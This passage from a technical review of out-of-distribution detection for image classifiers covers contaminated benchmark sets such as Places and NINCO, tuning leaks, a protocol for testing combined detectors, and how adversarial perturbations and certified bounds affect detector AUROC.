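If comparison with older work requires LSUN-R, researchers can report it separately, beside LSUN-FIX and the smoothness score. The smoothness score is a sum of squared pixel differences, so it needs no network and takes almost no time to compute. A detector that reaches 95% on LSUN-R has only matched this score, and its result on LSUN-FIX shows how much of that performance remains.

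## What a fair test set requires

Tests of ImageNet classifiers use larger photographs than CIFAR tests, so they largely avoid the resizing fault in LSUN-R. Their most common weakness is that many images labelled OOD contain objects from ImageNet's thousand classes.

### OOD images without ID objects

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if no training class is visible anywhere in it, even in the background. The paper examines 400 random images from each of the common test sets and finds two kinds of contamination. Some OOD classes fall entirely within an ImageNet class. For example, the Places set includes hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Other images contain an ID object by chance, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

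If c is the share of contaminated images, then

measured FPR = c × (share of contaminated images accepted) + (1 − c) × (FPR on clean images).

In the Places test set, 59.5% of the images that are labeled OOD are actually ID. A perfect detector with its threshold set to accept 95% of ID images would accept about 95% of these mislabeled images and reject all the others, so its measured FPR@95 would be about 57%.

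A stronger classifier can therefore get a worse result. One test photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the background contains oranges, an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with confidence low enough to reject the image, and the test counted this as a success.

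Cleaning the sets changed the results considerably. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, removing the contaminated images from Places lowered FPR@95 from 59.5% to 39.9% for MSP and from 58.3% to 32.0% for Mahalanobis distance, whose lead grew from 1.2 points to 7.9. By the formula above, Mahalanobis distance had accepted about 76% of the contaminated images and MSP about 73%, so the original set had penalized Mahalanobis distance slightly more for correct decisions. Only about 150 clean Places images remained, so the exact gap is uncertain, but Mahalanobis distance also improved more than MSP on the other three sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues compared.

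Contamination can also reward a detector for rejecting ID objects. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a vision transformer with 91.5% accuracy, and reported the lowest FPR@95 on each set. The table compares these results with a perfect detector's scores, all in percent.

| Test set | Images with ID objects | FPR@95, perfect detector | FPR@95, best of 21 |
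|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 57 | 25.3 |
| Species | 57.0 | 54 | 40.2 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 51 | 30.0 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 40 | 33.1 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24 | 21.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5 | 5.8 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 2 | 1.2 |

On nine of the eleven sets that both papers cover, the best detector scored lower than a perfect one would. On Places, it must have rejected more than half of the images that contain ImageNet objects. Some of those rejections may be sensible, since a user might not want a desert road classified as "pole" because of a pole beside it. But a lower score on these sets does not reliably mean better OOD detection.

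This contamination matters when the gains from combining scores are small. If a second score lowers FPR on the clean Places images by 8 points and has no effect on the contaminated ones, the measured FPR falls by only 3.2 points, because only 40% of the images are clean. If the second score instead makes the detector wrongly reject another 8% of the contaminated images, the measured FPR falls by 4.8 points, so the worse combination gets the better result.

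Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid the problem. They inspected every image and dropped any that was doubtful, using a vision transformer's five best guesses to help them remember the thousand classes. NINCO is small, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, but the classes make failures easy to locate. The best detector they tested, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of donuts as in-distribution. It tended to confuse them with sea lions and bagels, respectively.

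The contaminated sets are still used alongside NINCO. Zhang and colleagues average NINCO with SSB-hard to get their near-OOD result for ImageNet, and their far-OOD group includes Textures. The ImageNet averages from their benchmark in the earlier sections are therefore partly affected by this contamination.

### OOD classes that the network never trained on

Training data can also contaminate a test if it includes the class that is supposed to be OOD. In Balachandran's document test, that class was memos, and retraining the network without them raised the main detector's AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

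The leak affected other detectors less. Mahalanobis distance's score rose from 55.5% to 93.7% after the correction, and nearest-neighbour distance's rose from 63.4% to 92.4%. Nearest-neighbour distance led the main detector by 31 points with the leak but by only about one without it, so a comparison on the leaked test would have greatly exaggerated its advantage.

Balachandran proposes suspecting such a leak when a classifier trained with OOD labels separates ID from OOD inputs almost perfectly but the best detector fitted to ID data alone stays below 65%. On CIFAR networks, this rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and one of 32 clean tests. Among 24 standard benchmark pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 as ID with CIFAR-10 as OOD, a pair that is hard but has no such leak. A flag is therefore a reason to check the training classes. An easy way to check is to replace the suspect class with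 one that was never in training. In the document test, that replacement alone brought AUROC to 93.6% without retraining.

### New classes without a new style

Even clean OOD images can differ from the training data in style, camera or subject matter as well as in class. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test set designed to differ from the training data in class and in as little else as possible. They took the images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, so the same process had gathered both the training and OOD images.

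Classes with different names can still overlap. ImageNet-21K has a class called "frozen dessert", for example, which includes ice cream, one of the thousand ImageNet classes. The researchers therefore removed every class above or below an ImageNet class in WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy that defines the labels. They also removed all organisms, because categories such as "herbivore" overlap with others. Finally, they spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can tell apart from ImageNet's, which excluded pairs such as viola and violin. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

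The table shows AUROC percentages averaged over 13 convolutional networks. In the first two columns, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last column, they come from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R as ID, ImageNet-OOD as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
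| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |

ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but lost to it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues tested eight alternatives to MSP, and none beat it by as much as a point on ImageNet-OOD. Every score in the last column is below 50%, which means the detectors rated known objects in an unusual style as more likely to be out-of-distribution than new objects in the usual style, although MSP was the least affected.

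The gains on ImageNet-OOD may also be smaller simply because its classes are harder than those in OpenImage-O. To account for this, Yang and colleagues used a separate network, trained without ImageNet, to measure how far each image lay from its nearest ImageNet image, then compared ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD images at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the ImageNet-R images more easily.

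One photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity. After the researchers zoomed in on it, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence on 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. But the photograph's ViM score, which had been higher than those of 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, was now higher than those of only 61.6%.

They also ran detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about any class. AUROC stayed near 50% on ImageNet-OOD, as it should, but the detectors scored heavily blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID. The test is less informative for scores such as Mahalanobis distance, which are fitted to ID images even when the network is untrained. Still, it shows that a detector can respond to blur without any knowledge of classes.

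If users want a blurred dog classified as a dog, the test should penalise a detector that flags it as out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues do this by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the in-distribution test data, a setup they call *full-spectrum* detection. With these images included, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points for most methods. MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

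### OOD images from inside ImageNet

The test set of Rozumnyi and colleagues comes even closer to the training distribution, because its images come from ImageNet's own validation set. A recent relabelling project assigned none of the thousand classes to 2,597 of those images. Two annotators examined each one, and a third joined to settle disagreements. They used an AI-generated description, reverse image search and pictures of the most similar ImageNet classes. They found a valid ImageNet object in 962 images and could not agree on a label for 980. The remaining 655 images, which show 522 other concepts, became Fi-ImageNet-1k. One of them shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that was labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet.

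The best of the 21 detectors on EVA02-L was Mahalanobis distance with normalised features. It had an FPR@95 of 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, against 16.9% on NINCO, where it was also the best. On ImageNet-OOD the lowest figure was 18.8%. Sampling error cannot explain the gap. For n images and a true rate p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which is never more than two points for 655 images.

These images are an extreme selection, because people had already mistaken each of them for a member of an ImageNet class. A detector that accepts 65% of them may accept a much smaller share of the OOD inputs it receives in use. Mistakes in the training data may also contribute to the high acceptance rate. ImageNet's training images went through similar checks, and if they contain similar mistakes, the classifiers have learned to accept a few barbs as electric rays, which would be a small class leak.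 This is probably not the main cause, because models without any ImageNet-specific training did no better with ordinary scores.

Those models were vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names. With a(x, t) for the exponentiated similarity between image x and label t, one of their scores is

s(x) = Σ a(x, ID labels) / [Σ a(x, ID labels) + Σ a(x, negative labels)],

where the negative labels name things outside the ID classes. For a model called SigLIP2-g, the best score without negative labels had an FPR@95 of 71.8%. Adding about 19,600 labels that a language model had generated as close relatives of the ID classes lowered it to 51.3%. With the true labels of the 522 concepts, which no user would have, it was 6.0%. So the model could tell most of these images apart once it had the right words.

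### Near and far results reported separately

An average over easy and hard test sets can hide a loss on the hard ones. In Zhang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance was five points worse than MSP on the two near-OOD sets and five points better on the three far-OOD sets. Averaged over all five, nearest-neighbour distance would score 82.6% and MSP 81.5%. A user who expects unfamiliar animals rather than textures would choose the wrong score based on that average.

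Zhang and colleagues also note that near-OOD results have improved more slowly than far-OOD results, perhaps because researchers mostly used far-OOD sets when designing their methods. Each of their near-OOD groups includes a set from the same source as the ID data, such as CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which limits covariate shift. Sorting the ImageNet sets by how difficult they are for detectors is still somewhat circular.

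Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, could separate ID from OOD images by the objects they show. Their dataset contains over 3.1 million photographs, in 444 classes, of small items falling through an industrial sorting machine. The ID classes are foods, such as seven kinds of almond product or twelve varieties of wheat. Other foods are near-OOD, and glass, stones and other non-food items are far-OOD. "Extreme" OOD images are ordinary photographs from datasets such as ImageNet and Places. The machine handled one class at a time and the team cleaned it between runs, so contamination should be rare.

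Averaged over four classification tasks and two architectures, the Gram score accepted 35.7% of near-OOD items, 19.8% of far-OOD items and none of the extreme images. MSP accepted 68.8%, 60.7% and 57.2% of the same three groups. Even the Gram score, the best detector, failed on some obviously foreign objects. On the almond task, it accepted 57.6% of cigarette butts and 90.6% of wood pellets.

Krumpl and colleagues argue that a factory cannot throw away 5% of good product, so they also report the FPR at the threshold that accepts 99% of ID items. At that threshold, the Gram score accepted 54.6% of near-OOD items. They say their dataset is the first large enough for this measure, which is debatable. The almond task has about 2,700 ID test images, so only about 27 fall below the threshold. The 45,000 ImageNet images that Zhang and colleagues use would leave 450.

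### No tuning on the test images

Many detectors have adjustable settings, and choosing them with the OOD images used for testing makes the results too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues list this among the common errors in the field. In their benchmark, they tune on separate images whose classes do not appear in the test, such as 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR classifiers. Outliers for training come from yet other classes. For the full ImageNet, they provide no training outliers because they found it hard to collect images that do not overlap with the test sets.

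Outlier exposure was close to perfect on small benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues traced much of its success to this kind of overlap, as its training outliers lay near the OOD test images in feature space. It performed poorly on larger benchmarks, where no single collection of outliers covers the possible shifts. Scores that depend on the length of the feature vector, such as the maximum logit, remained useful there.

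Tuning on the test set is hard to avoid, even in careful work. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried vocabularies of different sizes taken from WordNet and kept the size that did better on the test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, for seven of their eight vision-language models. This helped a baseline, so it does not weaken their case for generated labels, but it makes the baseline's figure slightly too good. Choosing which scores to include in a combined detector is also a form of tuning.

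### Several test sets, because rankings change

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using the same architecture and no tuning on OOD images. None of the three was consistently best. Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs and a lower one on four. MSP did worse than each of the other two methods on 14 pairs and better than each on two.

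The ranking also depended on the amount of training data. When the researchers used only a tenth of it, ODIN beat Mahalanobis distance on 13 of the 16 pairs. They attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. Tuning both methods on OOD images changed the counts, but the ranking still reversed. Mahalanobis distance was ahead on 11 pairs with the full data and on six with a tenth of it.

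Two artificial two-dimensional examples show why no score can always be best. In one, the OOD points lie far from both classes and from the boundary between them. MSP is highest there, so its AUROC is 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, where MSP is low, and a few stray ID points lie among them. MSP's AUROC is then 100% and the distance score's is 32.5%. Both scores work as designed in both examples, and Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the general problem is too broad to have a single best method.

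Larger comparisons also show that a detector's ranking depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH was the best method on ImageNet among those that leave training unchanged, with 78.2% on near-OOD and 95.7% on far-OOD images, but on CIFAR-10 it reached only 75.3% and 78.5%, well below MSP. The Gram score, by contrast, ranked first on the industrial images but was among the weakest on ImageNet, with 61.7% and 79.7%. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that objects photographed one at a time against a constant background produce more regular features, which suits scores built on feature statistics. Testing a combination only on ImageNet or only on industrial images could therefore lead to choosing detectors that work poorly on other images.

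### What pretrained networks have already seen

Large networks now often learn from huge image collections before training on the ID classes, so they may have already seen the data used to test OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues argue that pretraining on ImageNet-21K can inflate results on ImageNet-OOD, because its images come from the same collection. Li and colleagues found a sudden rise in AUROC among networks pretrained this way, which supports that argument.

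Bitterwolf and colleagues found no similar effect on NINCO. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped detection, but not noticeably more for the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K also contains. The two findings may be compatible, because a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have trained on some of the photographs in ImageNet-OOD. Most NINCO photographs come from other sources, so the network may have trained on a class without training on the test photographs.

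Hardly any everyday object can safely be called new to a model trained on web-scale data, and this applies to Fi-ImageNet-1k too. Its annotators could use reverse image search because copies of such photographs are on public web pages, where the developers of a vision-language model could also have collected them. SigLIP2-g's result of 6.0% with the correct labels suggests that it had learned most of the 522 concepts.

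But pretraining on images of an object does not guarantee that a detector will reject it. DINOv3, a pretrained network with 6.7 billion parameters, still accepted 64.4% of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, even with the detection score that worked best for it. The kind of pretraining matters as well as the amount. On NINCO, a vision transformer with ordinary ImageNet-21K pretraining was better at detection than similar transformers with CLIP pretraining, which uses images and captions, even though several of the CLIP-based models classified images more accurately.

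Researchers need separate tests for whether a system rejects inputs outside its list of classes and whether it detects something truly new. A pretrained network is fair to use in the first test, because users benefit from whatever it has learned. The second test requires a network trained only on ID data, or images that no earlier training could have included. Specialised collections such as ICONIC-444 came close to providing such images when they were new, but ICONIC-444 is now public and will stop being suitable once developers train on it.

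### A protocol for a combined detector

The requirements so far apply to any detector. A test of a combination also has to show that the combining caused the gain.

1. Use the same trained network for the combination and for each part. Training alone can change the results by several points: in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a method of distorting training images called AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%. If the combination uses an ensemble, run the dedicated detector on every member and average its scores too.

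2. Report each part alone, next to the combination, and include a control in which random noise or a close variant of the first score takes the place of the second. Repeat the comparison over several training runs.

3. Fit the weights, the scaling and the threshold on ID validation images only, and fix the choice of parts before looking at the test. If OOD examples are available, take them from classes outside the test and report that version separately.

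4. Give AUROC and FPR@95 for each dataset before any average. For an ImageNet classifier, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are a reasonable start, with Fi-ImageNet-1k as a hard case and full-spectrum images to check for false alarms on known classes. Those who need SSB-hard, Places or Textures for comparison with older work can add the cleaned samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues released.

5. State how uncertain the gain is. At fixed thresholds, the two detectors differ only on images that one accepts and the other rejects. If there are m of these among n OOD images, the standard error of the difference in FPR is roughly √m / n. Suppose they disagree on a tenth of the images. A gain of one point is then about 2.4 standard errors on NINCO but less than one on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The calculation treats images as independent, which is optimistic for a set with only 64 classes.

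6. Report the cost in training runs, passes through the network, memory and time per image. Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 images and found that some took orders of magnitude longer than MSP. A combination that needs five networks should at least beat the energy score averaged over the same five.

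## Adversarial perturbations as a test

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a particular network fail. The photographs in NINCO and LSUN, by contrast, were not chosen to defeat a particular detector. Papers usually limit the change to each pixel value to at most ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 allows one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, and ε = 8/255 allows eight steps, about 3% of the scale.

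Research on OOD detection uses these images for three purposes, and a good result for one purpose is weak evidence about the others.

| Purpose | Altered images | Aim of the alteration | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack detection | ID | Change the predicted class | Reject the altered images |
| Worst-case OOD detection | ID, OOD or both | Make the detector err | Decide as if the images were unaltered |
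| Adversarial tuning | ID, before the test | Change the predicted class | Learn from them in place of OOD examples |

In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) call the worst-case problem *robust OOD detection*. They place attack detection under *unified robustness*, the search for one method that handles both OOD inputs and attacks on the classifier.

### Detecting attacks on the classifier

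Lee and colleagues used attack detection as a second test of Mahalanobis distance. The detector had to separate ordinary test images from copies altered by four standard attacks. It combined distances from several layers using a logistic regression trained on examples of the same attack. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 99.9% for FGSM, which alters the image in one step, and 99.6% for BIM, which takes several smaller steps. It was 91.6% for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction.

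When the regression was trained only on FGSM images, its AUROC was still 98.9% for BIM but fell to 78.1% for DeepFool. A combined detector in the same comparison, which paired a density score with the classifier's confidence, did much worse. On a DenseNet, its AUROC for BIM was 96.8% after training on BIM images but 3.1% after training on FGSM images, so it ranked the images almost exactly backwards. A likely cause is that a one-step attack like FGSM often produces a wrong answer with low confidence, while a repeated attack like BIM produces one with very high confidence. A detector trained to treat low confidence as a sign of attack would then rate the BIM images as the least likely to be adversarial.

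*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) offers a reason why distance does better. Kamoi and Kobayashi split the 512 feature directions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet by how much the training data varied along each. The nine directions with the most variation gave a classification accuracy of 94.1%, the same as all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. Yet Mahalanobis distance in those 503 directions alone detected images of house numbers as well as the full score, with an AUROC of 94%. FGSM images also spread unusually far along these 503 directions. An attack aimed only at the predicted class can therefore also change the features along directions that the classifier hardly uses.

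Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, argue that an OOD detector should not reject these images, because a photograph of a cat with invisible changes still shows a cat. In their tests at ε = 1/255, detectors accepted most of the attacked images. With the threshold set to reject 5% of unaltered ID images, Mahalanobis distance rejected 7.1% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and MSP rejected 10.8%. On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance rejected 4.3% and MSP rejected 0.1%.

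Lee and colleagues trained their Mahalanobis detector's regression on attacked images, whereas Chen and colleagues trained theirs on OOD images. This may explain why the two sets of results look incompatible. The attacks may also have differed in strength.

A user who wants to accept only correct answers still has reason to reject an attacked image, because the classifier gets it wrong. Attack detection therefore belongs more with selective classification than with OOD detection. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used attacks on classifiers to test 16 detectors that work on an existing classifier. They rated only Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance as even partly robust. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the other 14 may be correctly accepting ID images.

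### The worst case within a bound

An adversary who knows about the detector can attack it directly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that recognises traffic signs. The detector could accept an altered picture of a mailbox, which the classifier might then label a stop sign. The detector could also reject an altered stop sign, so that the car ignores it.

For a confidence score s, the worst case replaces each image's score with the worst one that an allowed change δ can produce:

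ID image: s_low(x) = min over |δ| ≤ ε of s(x + δ)

OOD image: s_high(x) = max over |δ| ≤ ε of s(x + δ),

where |δ| is the largest change to any pixel value. Worst-case AUROC is the ordinary AUROC computed with s_low for ID images and s_high for OOD images.

Suppose an ID image scores 7, an OOD image scores 4, and an allowed change can move either score by 2. Lowering only the ID score to 5 or raising only the OOD score to 6 still leaves the ID image with the higher score. Altering both images gives the ID image 5 and the OOD image 6, so the detector ranks the pair wrongly. Results therefore depend heavily on which images the adversary can change.

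There are too many allowed changes to test them all. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and even if each can move by at most one brightness step, there are about 3 to the power of 3,072 possibilities. Researchers therefore run an attack that searches for a damaging change. The AUROC under that attack is an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC, since a better search might lower it further. Most tests assume a *white-box* adversary, who knows the network's weights, rather than a *black-box* adversary, who does not and may have to compute the change on a different network.

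An attack on the classifier usually gives a poor bound because it is designed to find a change that produces the wrong class. That change may barely affect the detector's score, or may even raise it if the network assigns high confidence to the wrong class.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) compares attacks on the classifier with attacks on the detector for OSAD, a defence that earlier work had tested only with attacks on the classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and ε = 8/255, OSAD's AUROC was 81.3% when the attack targeted the classifier and 54.4% when it targeted the detector. Classification accuracy was 41.9% under the attack on the classifier and 77.7% under the attack on the detector. Testing a system with an attack on only one component can therefore make the other look robust when it isn't.

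### How far detection falls

Chen and colleagues used a white-box attack to alter both ID and OOD images by at most one brightness step. The table gives AUROC in percent before and after the attack, averaged over six OOD sets. ALOE is their own defence.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, before / after | CIFAR-100, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.6 / 10.3 | 71.9 / 2.4 |
| ODIN | 93.9 / 28.5 | 83.6 / 21.0 |
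| Mahalanobis | 88.5 / 32.5 | 70.9 / 17.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5 / 25.1 | 87.7 / 2.9 |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 98.6 / 34.3 | 90.1 / 20.0 |
| ALOE | 98.3 / 91.3 | 83.7 / 61.2 |
| ALOE with ODIN | 98.6 / 92.7 | 85.8 / 66.6 |

Under attack, every detector except ALOE performed far below chance. For outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, FPR@95 rose from 4.5% to almost 100%. Three of the six OOD sets were versions of LSUN and iSUN, so the results before the attack may overstate performance, but this cannot explain such a large drop. The attack had less effect on a traffic-sign classifier, whose AUROC fell from 98.5% to 73.3% with MSP and from 99.9% to 96.1% with outlier exposure.

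The rows for ODIN and Mahalanobis distance are probably too favourable. The attack on ODIN targeted the ordinary softmax output instead of ODIN's score, and the attack on Mahalanobis distance did not account for the step in which the detector alters the image. Adding ODIN to outlier exposure raised AUROC under attack by nine points on CIFAR-10, but some or all of this gain could be due to the attack targeting the wrong score. The same problem can arise with any combination if the attack targets only one of its parts.

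Azizmalayeri and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and attacked the ID images alone, the OOD images alone, and both together. They argue that even this larger perturbation doesn't change an image's meaning. The next table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD sets.

| Detector | No attack | ID images altered | OOD images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
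| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ALOE with MSP | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

The vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC without an attack and the lowest when the attack altered the ID images. MSP was more vulnerable than Mahalanobis distance to attacks on the OOD images. Attacking only the OOD images would therefore make Mahalanobis distance look much more robust than MSP, and attacking only the ID images would suggest the opposite.

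### What robust training recovers

ALOE extends outlier exposure by altering both the ID images and the outliers used in training, choosing the most damaging alterations within the bound. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC under attack of 66.7% when they trained only on altered ID images, 78.4% when they added unaltered outliers, and 91.3% when they altered the outliers too.

This protection did not hold for larger changes. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests, ALOE with MSP had an AUROC of only 28.7% at ε = 8/255 when both in-distribution and OOD inputs were altered, although they had trained it for changes of that size. Its AUROC without an attack was also much lower than in Chen and colleagues' tests, at 84.3% against 98.3%. The two papers used different OOD sets, so this difference does not show exactly how much the stronger training lowered AUROC.

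A detector trained to resist attacks on OOD images can still be vulnerable to attacks on ID images, as ATOM shows. During training, ATOM selects outliers that are hard for the network and alters half of them, but it leaves the ID images unaltered. Karunanayake and colleagues report that ATOM greatly lowered FPR@95 under attacks on OOD images. However, its AUROC was 15.6% under Azizmalayeri and colleagues' attack on ID images.

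Azizmalayeri and colleagues' defence, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), learns to tell ID features from outlier features. Some outlier features come from photographs of food, and others from a generator that learns to fool the discriminator. ATD requires features from a classifier already trained to resist attacks. With features from an ordinary classifier, its AUROC fell to 2.9% when both ID and outlier inputs were attacked.

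ATD did better even though it faced a 100-step attack and most other methods faced a 10-step one. But its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 55.3%, barely above chance, when both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were altered. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it was five points behind the vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance. That gap matters more to a user who expects unfamiliar objects than to one who expects an attacker.

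### Certified detectors

A *certified* detector comes with a proof that no allowed change can raise an OOD image's confidence above a stated limit. Karunanayake and colleagues describe two such methods, GOOD and ProoD. Both use *interval bound propagation*, which starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates, layer by layer, the range each unit in the network could reach. The last step gives an upper limit on the confidence. If the limit for a photograph of an aeroplane is below the detector's threshold, no change within ε can make the detector accept it.

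The limit can be much too high, because the calculation treats related quantities as if they varied independently. Suppose two units output the value of the same pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can grow from layer to layer, so the network needs training that keeps the ranges narrow.

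ProoD applies this training to a separate discriminator between ID and OOD images and combines it with a standard classifier for the ID classes.

Replacing every OOD image's confidence with its proven upper limit gives the *guaranteed AUROC*. No attack covered by the certificate can lower AUROC below this value, whereas an empirical test can't rule out a stronger attack. If the guaranteed AUROC is 60% and the strongest known attack lowers AUROC to 80%, the worst case lies between 60% and 80%.

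But the proof applies only to the chosen kind and size of change. Karunanayake and colleagues also define the worst case for these measures using changes to OOD images only, so an adversary might still get good ID inputs rejected. Certificates for ordinary classification are similarly limited. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) note in *Attacking Bayes* that these certificates cover only much smaller changes than the usual attacks make.

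A low upper bound on OOD confidence is useful only if ID confidence stays above it. A detector that gives every image the same score is robust to every attack, but its AUROC is 50%.

### Attacked images in place of OOD examples

When users lack OOD examples for tuning a detector, attacked ID images are a convenient substitute, because anyone with a classifier can make them.

Lee and colleagues tuned Mahalanobis distance on FGSM images and then tested it on real OOD data. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC on house numbers was 97.6%, only slightly below the 98.1% reached by tuning on house numbers themselves. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on FGSM images instead of the OOD data lowered AUROC from 98.4% to 84.4% on house numbers and from 98.2% to 82.3% on LSUN. With the same ResNet, ODIN's AUROC on house numbers fell further, from 93.9% to 72.0%, which is below the 79.5% that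 MSP reaches without any tuning.

Kamoi and Kobayashi combined ODIN with the Mahalanobis score by adding ODIN's score as an input to the logistic regression. They expected the two to complement each other, because ODIN depends on classification confidence, while Mahalanobis distance uses feature directions that matter little for classification. The table gives AUROC in percent for four of their 18 tests.

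| Network and ID data | OOD data | Tuned on the OOD data: Mahalanobis / with ODIN | Tuned on FGSM: Mahalanobis / with ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.1 / 99.4 | 67.5 / 38.2 |
| DenseNet, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 99.0 / 99.0 | 98.7 / 89.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 97.1 / 98.8 | 89.5 / 94.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 98.2 / 98.2 | 65.4 / 65.3 |

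Across the 18 tests with FGSM tuning, adding ODIN raised AUROC in five, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in seven. Average AUROC fell by about two points, mostly because of the 29-point loss in the first row.

Kamoi and Kobayashi explain that the attack manipulates the same confidence that ODIN uses. The regression may then learn the wrong direction for ODIN's score. If the FGSM images happen to have high confidence, the regression will treat high confidence as a sign that an image is OOD, although low confidence is the sign for real OOD images. The AUROC of 38.2%, well below chance, fits this explanation.

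A combined detector can also fail on attacks missing from its training data. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN to a Mahalanobis variant that ignores class labels, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. Adding ODIN raised AUROC on DeepFool from 76.9% to 84.4% when the regression that combines the scores was trained on DeepFool images, but lowered AUROC on BIM from 98.1% to 9.0% when the regression was trained on FGSM images.

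The same pair of scores worked well when tuned on real OOD images, even if the test used different ones. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned detectors on house numbers, or on CIFAR-10 for classifiers trained on house numbers, and tested them on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. Adding ODIN to the original Mahalanobis score raised AUROC in eight of 12 tests and lowered it in none. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet tested on LSUN, it rose from 86.1% to 98.4%. Resizing faults may have inflated some of these figures, but the contrast suggests that the attacked images caused the damage, rather than combining the scores.

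Adversarial tuning also gives unstable results for a single score. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet and house numbers, Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 95.5% after FGSM tuning, while Kamoi and Kobayashi, whose code was based on theirs, found 67.5%. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, Lee and colleagues reported the lower figure, 84.4% compared with 93.2%. Kaur and colleagues' learned combination also took its weights from attacked images, so its mixed results are weak evidence against combining scores by a rule fixed on ID data.

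### Whether uncertainty adds protection

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, argue that uncertainty should help because an attack on a system that also checks uncertainty must change the predicted class without raising the uncertainty. They therefore measure the *joint success rate*, the share of all attacked images for which the attack both changes the class and escapes detection. If an attack changes the class of 90 images out of 100 and the detector catches 60 of those 90, the joint success rate is 30%.

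Malinin and Gales applied this measure to Prior Networks, which predict a distribution over possible class probabilities in a single pass. Training on OOD images teaches the network to be highly uncertain outside the known classes. Malinin and Gales found it very hard to produce successful attacks, even with full knowledge of the detector.

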